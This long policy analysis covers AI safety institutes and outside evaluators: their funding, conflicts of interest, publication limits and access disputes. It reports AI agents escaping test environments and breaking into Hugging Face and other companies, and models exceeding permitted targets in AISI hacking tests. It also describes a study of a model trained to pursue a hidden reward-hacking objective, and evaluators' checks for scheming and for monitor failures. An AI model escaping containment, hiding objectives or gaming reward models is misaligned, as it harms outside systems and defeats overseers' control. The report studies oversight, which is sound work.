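AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The American think tank IFP, in its estimate of what CAISI needs, assumes a typical salary of $195,200 and says senior researchers would have to earn more. Developers pay some specialists millions. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that testing experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more elsewhere, FedScoop reported.

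People who give up that much money are not obvious targets for a bribe. They are also an unusual group, and probably include many who already believe advanced AI is extremely dangerous. The pay gap could therefore make institutes harder for a developer to influence while making their staff more alike.

Low pay also encourages people to leave. Some AISI staff describe their work as a "tour of duty", and developers are obvious employers when it ends. PYMNTS reports that under a programme called the US Tech Force, companies such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta plan to lend employees to the government for limited periods and guarantee them their old jobs. A tester hired on those terms would know which company they were going back to, though the scheme is not specifically for AI testing.

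Hopes of a better job do not always make officials lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. It also found some signs of the opposite among those who joined firms in Washington. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because those lawyers moved to law firms, while an AI tester may join the company whose model they tested.

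### Philanthropic money in the talent pipeline

Many people first encounter AI safety through a fellowship or training programme before they work for an institute. The largest private funder of these programmes is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

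Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures had supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety over the previous year. His figure is an informed guess, and his charity has received Open Philanthropy grants. It also excludes spending by governments and developers.

Its grants have funded programmes for people at several stages of their careers. One recipient, MATS, is a research training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Another, the Constellation Institute, runs the Astra Fellowship, which Wallich now manages after leaving AISI. GovInsider describes the fellowship as a way to ease hiring bottlenecks and make specialists easier to find. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch, places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think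 tanks and pays them during their placements.

A placement fellowship gives a small office help it could not otherwise afford. It also lets an outside funder decide who enters a pool of candidates that several offices share. Each office can still reject candidates and direct its fellow's work, so the funder has more influence over who is available than over what any one fellow does.

Government agencies are looking for similar help. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers experts guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropists could fund large fellowship programmes and other projects. The foundation could give CAISI more recruits to choose from, but it would also let developers and donors help pay for them.

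Governments and developers also jointly support some research funds. The British government launched AISI's Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Canada's AI institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 projects, the fund had £27 million from AISI and its partners. Researchers who may later advise the British or Canadian institute can therefore receive money from a fund that both institutes and a developer support.

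### The criticism of 2023 and the funders' ties

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for staff who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told him that these staff drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that remedies such as licensing advanced AI would protect leading companies with ties to the funder.

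Politico's European edition had published a similar account of the British government a month earlier. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* described the influence of people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many AI safety researchers and donors. Together, the articles suggested that the same network of people and money had gained influence in two governments at about the same time.

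Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies through its fellows. Open Philanthropy stressed its independence from the AI companies. Neither reply rules out less deliberate influence, since a programme can favour one outlook through its choice of applicants and teachers without instructing anyone.

Primary records show close ties between the funder and developers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, Karnofsky went to work there in 2025, and Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute.

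Some of the donors had also invested in Anthropic. The company's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round listed Moskovitz among the investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to AI safety, led the round.

These records show that the same small circle has included donors, company founders and a government official, and that donors had a financial interest in one developer's success. They do not show that a donor used a grant to obtain a favourable policy or test result, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would require. The OpenAI grant is also a poor example of hidden influence, because the funder itself published the conflicts of interest.

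### The defence of philanthropic funding

For many researchers, the alternative to philanthropic funding is funding from AI developers. Hatheway points out that academics often need corporate partnerships to get enough computing power, and that this affects the questions they ask. Public budgets are small for the task, particularly in the United States, where CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. If philanthropists withdrew, some critics of the industry would lose their jobs and others would have to seek money from the companies they criticize.

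Open Philanthropy has also funded people who disagree sharply. It gave grants over several years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to developing more powerful AI, and it supported Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Three people left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as fast as possible. A donor trying to enforce one policy would be unlikely to fund both groups.

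However, they agree that AI could soon transform the world, which many other people doubt. Their public disagreement about how to respond can hide this shared assumption. Anyone measuring the effect of funding has to decide which opinions to compare.

The debate over CAISI's budget shows how easily a pattern of grants can mislead. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that CAISI needs more money and authority. IFP, which has had grants from the same source, says the agency needs at least $84 million a year. Caleb Watney, who co-founded IFP, is now Coefficient Giving's managing director of public policy. These ties could look like a single campaign run through several organizations, but people with very different interests can reach the same conclusion, sometimes because the case for it is good. Kratsios also told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, and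 the Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked for the same thing.

### Industry capture and agreement about risks

Critics of the pipeline often complain of both industry capture and convergence, but these are separate claims that require different evidence. Institutes converge when they come to agree on which risks deserve attention, perhaps because their staff read the same work and trained in the same programmes.

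Convergence among regulators can hurt developers. AISI, whose staff worry a good deal about catastrophic misuse, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. An institute captured by a developer would be more likely to overlook such gaps. But AISI could be tough on every company and still miss a harm that nobody in its circle considers important.

Some evidence suggests that the institutes' priorities are converging. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and the manipulation of people. Hatheway, who wants more attention paid to data privacy and the reliability of information, says that CAISI largely focuses on national security risks. Araujo and colleagues report that in 2024 some analysts similarly thought the first institutes might neglect fairness and bias. They also note a concern that close relations with industry could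 affect the institutes' impartiality.

Philanthropy is only one possible cause of this agreement. Governments care about weapons and cyberattacks for their own reasons, and intelligence agencies would direct an institute towards those subjects even without donor-funded fellowships. CAISI kept working on them under an administration that rejected its chosen director for having worked at Anthropic. The risks may also simply be serious, in which case competent people would tend to agree about them.

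Developers can still benefit from convergence they did not cause. If institutes spend their limited time on catastrophic misuse, a company whose product causes a different harm faces less scrutiny. This would count as capture only if a company had encouraged the convergence for its own gain.

### Whether common funding causes common conclusions

Donors choose people whose views they find persuasive, so agreement among a donor's grantees does not show that funding pressure shaped what they think. A researcher may have reached those views years before applying. For a network of regulators, such selection can be as harmful as pressure, since both leave the institutes with people who think alike. More varied recruitment would address selection, while longer grants with fewer conditions would reduce the pressure on people who fear losing their funding.

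One good test of whether funding changes experts' opinions would be to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If their opinions were alike beforehand and diverged afterwards, funding would be a likely cause. Researchers could also give the same model records to testers with different funders, without naming the developer, and ask each to rate the danger. A third test could use the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which ended a large charitable fund that had supported AI safety. Comparing what the fund's former grantees wrote before and after the collapse could show whether losing a donor changed what they said.

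*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 comparisons of drug and medical device studies by funding source. Studies paid for by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Manufacturers have a direct interest in selling the product under test, so the size of that effect is weak evidence of how funding from a donor with mixed motives would affect research.

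Most research on AI funding has documented the money without testing its effects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, traced large technology companies' funding of computer scientists at four universities but did not test whether it changed the recipients' conclusions. No published study appears to have tested this for philanthropic funding of AI safety, or to have compared test results from institutes whose staff came through the same fellowships with results from institutes whose staff did not.

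## Evaluation organizations that work for both developers and governments

Few people can test advanced AI models, and few organizations do it professionally. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the number of such organizations at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Developers bring them in to examine new models, and governments use some of the same ones. A mistake or bias at one evaluator could therefore affect several developers and regulators at once.

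### Who tests for whom

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers it had worked with: the American and British AI institutes and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). These may not be fully independent checks, because the British institute already had ties to two of the private evaluators. In 2023 its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced partnerships with METR (then ARC Evals), Apollo Research and Faculty, a British company now owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

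Six evaluators were prominent in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether AI systems could escape human control. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce, another nonprofit, examines how models behave, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests how well models can hack. Accenture joined the field in September 2026, when Anthropic took on evaluators from Faculty.

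| Evaluator | Developers | Government work | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI; in talks with Anthropic | British taskforce partner, 2023 | Donors; developers provide free use of models | Its findings, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, Anthropic | British taskforce partner, 2023 | Unclear | Two reports on OpenAI, which may remove secrets but not unwelcome findings |
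| Transluce | OpenAI | None confirmed | Unclear | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | None confirmed | Unclear | Some lessons, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Irregular | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google | None confirmed | Clients and venture investors | For OpenAI, reports that the company has approved |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Faculty was a British taskforce partner, 2023 | Anthropic | Unclear |

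Governments don't always publish their contracts, so "none confirmed" does not mean that none exists. Where payment is "unclear", the evaluator works for OpenAI, whose policy is to offer all its assessors payment, although some decline it. Apollo Research's work with Anthropic has not always produced a verdict. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

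### Payment and other ties

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company pays evaluators in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Under that policy OpenAI can't buy a good report outright, but an evaluator still has an interest in getting the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

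METR avoids this problem by relying on donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments are almost five times CAISI's 2026 budget, though donors may spread them over several years.

METR also said OpenAI did not pay for its review of the company's most serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate.

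An evaluator that runs on donations and refuses developers' money can still depend on their goodwill. NPR reports that METR disclosed that it benefits from access to unreleased models and free computing power, and that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. None of this proves that METR softened a finding, and METR published the information itself.

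Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work, and another part of Accenture helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products. Accenture could therefore lose the evaluation contract and hurt its other business if it published a damaging evaluation. But it is large enough to survive losing one client, which a firm of 35 people might not be. Anthropic says pooled or government money should eventually pay for such work.

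### Who controls publication

An evaluator can raise an alarm only if it can share its findings. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treated evaluators' results on unreleased models as the company's confidential information, so evaluators needed its written approval to publish them. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts did not limit its veto to those grounds.

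OpenAI also had a great deal of control in a test in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own. The summary still reported serious flaws in the system.

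Apollo Research later obtained better terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers of its report would at least know that something was missing.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September 2026. Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, along with protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Each organization has its own task:

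- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended.
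- Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

Dividing the work among four assessors lets them examine more dangers, but fewer of them check each one. Apollo Research and METR may overlap, since both will examine whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model. If Transluce overlooks a gap in OpenAI's tests, though, the other three may have no reason to look for it.

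Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role is closest to ordinary contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI has considered buying is an awkward choice to evaluate OpenAI.

Critics say that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo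 can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in its announcement.

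OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has a legitimate reason to be cautious, because an outsider who can read everything could take trade secrets to a competitor. The agreements give the assessors source code, training data and unreleased models, which OpenAI had no legal duty to share. This is a clear improvement on testing a finished model for a few days, though OpenAI still has considerable control over what the assessors see.

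### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on developers' employees who know where problems might be. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents reason. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside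 safety organizations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the dismissals would frighten other employees who worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear rules on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

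The public evidence does not show which account is right. The two could overlap, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship. In November it announced METR as one of four assessors, although with the narrower assignment.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees afraid to speak to outsiders. METR, Apollo Research and the national institutes would then all lose the same source of information, even if OpenAI did not influence any of them directly. But nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to weaken oversight or that any evaluator's findings changed, so this is not an established case of correlated capture.

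### How one supplier's error affected four developers

The clearest failure of a shared evaluator was accidental. Irregular ran hacking exercises for several developers in a test environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. A configuration error left the environment connected, and models from four companies broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

Anthropic's tests were among them. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents and traced all three to Irregular's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The other developers followed over the next seven weeks.

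| Developer | How it learned of the problem | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began reviewing its own records on 23 July and found the incidents the next day | End of July |
| OpenAI | Heard from Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Heard from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July | 18 September |

*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that Meta named Irregular as its testing partner. After Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, Irregular said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this changes what the incidents mean. Four developers separately losing control of their models would be strong evidence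 about the models, while one faulty test environment mainly raises questions about its supplier. People who treated the incidents as four independent warnings were therefore counting much of the same evidence four times.

The episode was a shared error, not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. There is no sign that any developer wanted the error, which embarrassed all four and did not make their models look safer. The error was a failure to contain the models, and it does not show that Irregular misjudged what the models could do. There is also no evidence that it changed any government's decision.

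A separate supplier might not have prevented such a failure. In July 2026 models also went beyond the permitted targets in tests at AISI, which ran its own environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. AISI counted 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The two testers made different mistakes, but both underestimated how hard it had become to contain a capable model during a hacking test. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this kind of coincidence.

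AISI's monitoring caught the activity three days after the tests began. The Google incidents at Irregular happened in May, but the developers learned of the problem only in late July. Anthropic reports that it told Irregular on 27 July what it had found. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. One customer's check appears to have helped warn the others, though the dates don't prove it. The main advantage of a shared supplier with attentive customers is that a fault found by one can lead to a repair for all.

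The public had less help. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's case came to light six weeks later. Irregular cited its continuing investigation, but confidentiality could also keep an evaluator silent. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat both the evaluator's work and the contract's terms as secret. An evaluator bound by such terms may be the first to discover an industry-wide problem and be unable to announce it.

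StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing to work with Irregular after the cybersecurity incidents, and describes it as one of the few specialists in advanced security tests. Defenders of shared suppliers argue that a scandal would drive away all of a supplier's customers, but so far that has not happened to Irregular. Customers may forgive an honest mistake more readily than a dishonest report, though they also have less freedom to leave when there are few alternatives.

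### How new state laws could change the field

American states have begun to write rules for evaluators, which they often call "independent verification organizations". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes several laws, four of which could affect how many evaluators there are.

| Law | What it requires or creates | Likely effect |
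|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | By 2028, verification organizations must earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods | Fewer organizations can claim the title, and no developer has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Officials and customers can see who is in the market |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo independent annual audits of catastrophic risks from 2028 | Auditors gain guaranteed customers |
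| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state can choose up to five organizations for a pilot | A few evaluators gain experience and standing |

Illinois's law could add the most evaluators, because an evaluator can hire and train staff more confidently when developers are legally required to buy audits. But if few newcomers are qualified by 2028, the existing evaluators will audit most of the large developers, and the overlap will grow. California's designation could help newcomers prove their quality, but the paperwork would burden a small firm more than Accenture.

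Regulators could also come to rely on the same official approval of evaluators. If other states accepted California's designation without checking it, a mistake by one California agency would affect them all. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further by requiring large developers to undergo an assessment every six months from organizations licensed through the Commerce Department. A developer that influenced the licensing rules could shape the whole field of evaluators without approaching any of them directly.

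OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the two California bills, and OpenAI has backed the use of verification organizations in the federal bill. The California laws don't oblige any developer to buy an evaluation, and the Illinois law applies only to large developers. So there is little reason so far to suspect, as a reader of Stigler might, that large companies are favouring rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

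Kalkar and colleagues worry more about who defines the evaluators' job. They write that developers now largely control what evaluators test, who pays and what becomes public, and that laws adopting this arrangement could make it permanent. They would extend independent evaluation to companies that use AI as well as those that build it. This would also give evaluators customers outside the small group of leading developers, so they would depend less on any one developer's favour.

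### A few strong evaluators or many

Concentrating evaluation in a few organizations has practical advantages. Tests of advanced models need rare skills, computing power and tight security, and a developer will share its secrets more readily with three trusted organizations than with 30. A large evaluator can also refuse poor terms more easily. METR, one of the best-known organizations in the field, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and splitting its experts among five new groups might leave none of them able to carry out a major investigation. Two METR employees and one outside researcher did the Hugging Face review in six days on site, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they knew were less reliable than people.

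Having more evaluators limits the damage any one of them can do. If Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each used a different supplier, Irregular's configuration error would have affected only one of them. Evaluators with different methods may also find different flaws, and a government that distrusts one report can ask for another. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that because evaluators need expertise, their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. New entrants from fields such as nuclear safety could weaken those ties, though they would need time to learn how AI models work.

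The benefit of having many evaluators depends largely on who chooses among them. If one evaluator in ten is lenient enough to pass a dangerous model, a developer that can sound out three has a 27% chance of finding a lenient one, and a developer that can sound out 20 has an 88% chance. Banks could shop among credit-rating agencies in the same way. If a public body picked the evaluator at random instead, the chance of getting a lenient one would stay at 10% no matter how many evaluators there were. The public body could also assign two evaluators, and both would be lenient only 1% of the time if their leniency were independent.

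Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want the field to grow quickly without lowering its standards. They propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but also have a stake in the rules. Their proposal would make a larger field safer, provided that the new supervisor did not depend on the same experts and developers as the evaluators it oversaw.

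## Who decides which regulators may test a model

The developer of an unreleased model decides which outsiders may test it, what they may see and for how long. In 2026 the American government also influenced that choice, and testers in several countries had no access to the same model at the same time.

### What access consists of

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the tester also gets a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can train the model further on chosen data. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and change the model's internal states.

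A tester also needs information from the developer, enough time and the right to publish. A restriction on any of these can spoil a test.

| Part of access | What can go wrong if a developer restricts it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The tester examines an early version that differs from the released one, or gets the model only after customers do |
| Safeguards switched off | The model refuses a dangerous request, and the tester can't tell whether it could have carried it out |
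| Safeguards switched on | The tester learns what the model can do, but not whether the public version would do it |
| Model internals | The tester misses abilities or hidden behaviour that don't appear in ordinary answers |
| Internal records | The tester can't check the developer's own results or see what its training data covered |
| Time | The tester runs ready-made tests and misses what a new or repeated one would find |
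| Right to publish | The tester finds a problem but can't warn anyone outside the company |

A thorough tester needs access to the model without its safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see how well they protect the public. A report that covers only one of these tests can exaggerate or understate the danger of the product customers receive.

Testers often have little time with a model. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat those that fail. Limits on the number of questions testers can ask also make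 problems easier to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can make 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it, while one who can make 5,000 has a 99% chance.

Developers have reasons to limit access to their models. Someone who sees enough of a model's internal probabilities can work out parts of its design, and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by hosting the tests on their own computers or premises. Longer tests can also delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

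### An experiment with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Anthropic, compared teams with different access to a language model that the researchers had trained to pursue an objective an auditor would not expect. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's answers. The researchers taught their model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including exploiting errors that the training had not rewarded.

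Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing anything about the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which had no training data and could only send the model questions, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to expose the objective, and using a tool that identifies the concepts active inside the model.

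This is direct evidence that restricted access can hide a serious problem from competent people, but it comes from one model and four teams. The fourth team might have failed for some other reason. The other three had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The researchers had also planted the objective, and an objective that arose by accident might be easier or harder to find.

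The result suggests that weak access can lead a whole network of institutes to make the same error. Ten institutes that could only question this model might all have missed its objective, even if they were honest and well funded.

### The access disputes of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations. AISI tested it and published its results about a week later. EU bodies had almost no insight into it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports on Politico's interviews with officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not tested the model.

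The article offers two explanations, both from observers rather than Anthropic. Anthropic had not put the model on the European market, so it did not yet face binding duties under EU law. The EU also lacked a technical counterpart to AISI, which had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but slow hiring and rigid pay made specialists hard to recruit. A general unwillingness to cooperate with the EU seems less likely, since Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice.

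In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Talks with Anthropic moved more slowly. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had met the company four or five times about Mythos but had not reached the point where he could discuss possible access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access.

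Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Months of argument followed over the kind of access, and the White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to the model. On 10 September Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Regnier confirmed this on the record, and the Commission said ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

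AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Bloomberg attributed this to an unnamed person, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

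The evidence for the next report is weaker. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

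The reported reversal also lacks official confirmation. On 11 October the Telegraph said that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which also relies on the Telegraph, adds that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change.

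Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, which is made by Google, a company the reported request did not mention. The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was confident about future testing, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

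By December AISI was publishing results for a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours.

OpenAI let AISI test a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards against hacking switched off. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the company replied that the public version had tighter safeguards. AISI's results appeared about two weeks after the model went on sale, too late for outsiders to use them to argue against its release.

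### The developer and its home government

A tester outside the United States therefore needs the developer's agreement and, at least for some models, the American government's consent. In April, AISI's technical skill and good relations with companies set it apart from European agencies. Those advantages did not get it access to Mythos 5.1 in September, when ENISA was also left without access.

A developer's home government can cut off all foreign regulators at once, and a list of regulators' staff, funders and methods would omit this shared dependence. Suppose a developer refuses each of four foreign institutes access to 20% of its models, for unrelated reasons. It will refuse all four access to the same model in only 0.16% of cases. If its government also blocks all foreign testing of 10% of the models, all four institutes will lose access in at least 10% of cases.

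The American institute might still test such a model. But by November it had stopped publishing its research, so it could warn officials without the public or other governments hearing about it. Under the any-alarm rule, the network would then depend on one institute that answers to the government that had excluded the others.

The White House had a reasonable argument for testing first. A model that can find security flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every additional tester is another place it could leak from. Going first would also give American agencies time to repair their own systems. Foreign testers lose some time if a short American review comes first, but they can still raise an alarm as long as they get the model before release. They lose much more if the review lasts until customers have the model.

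The episode doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because no published evidence suggests that the developers wanted it. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, which Stan quotes, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. But a developer that wanted to avoid foreign scrutiny could lobby one government instead of refusing several institutes. It could then present their exclusion as a matter of national security, and the institutes would have no improper approach to expose.

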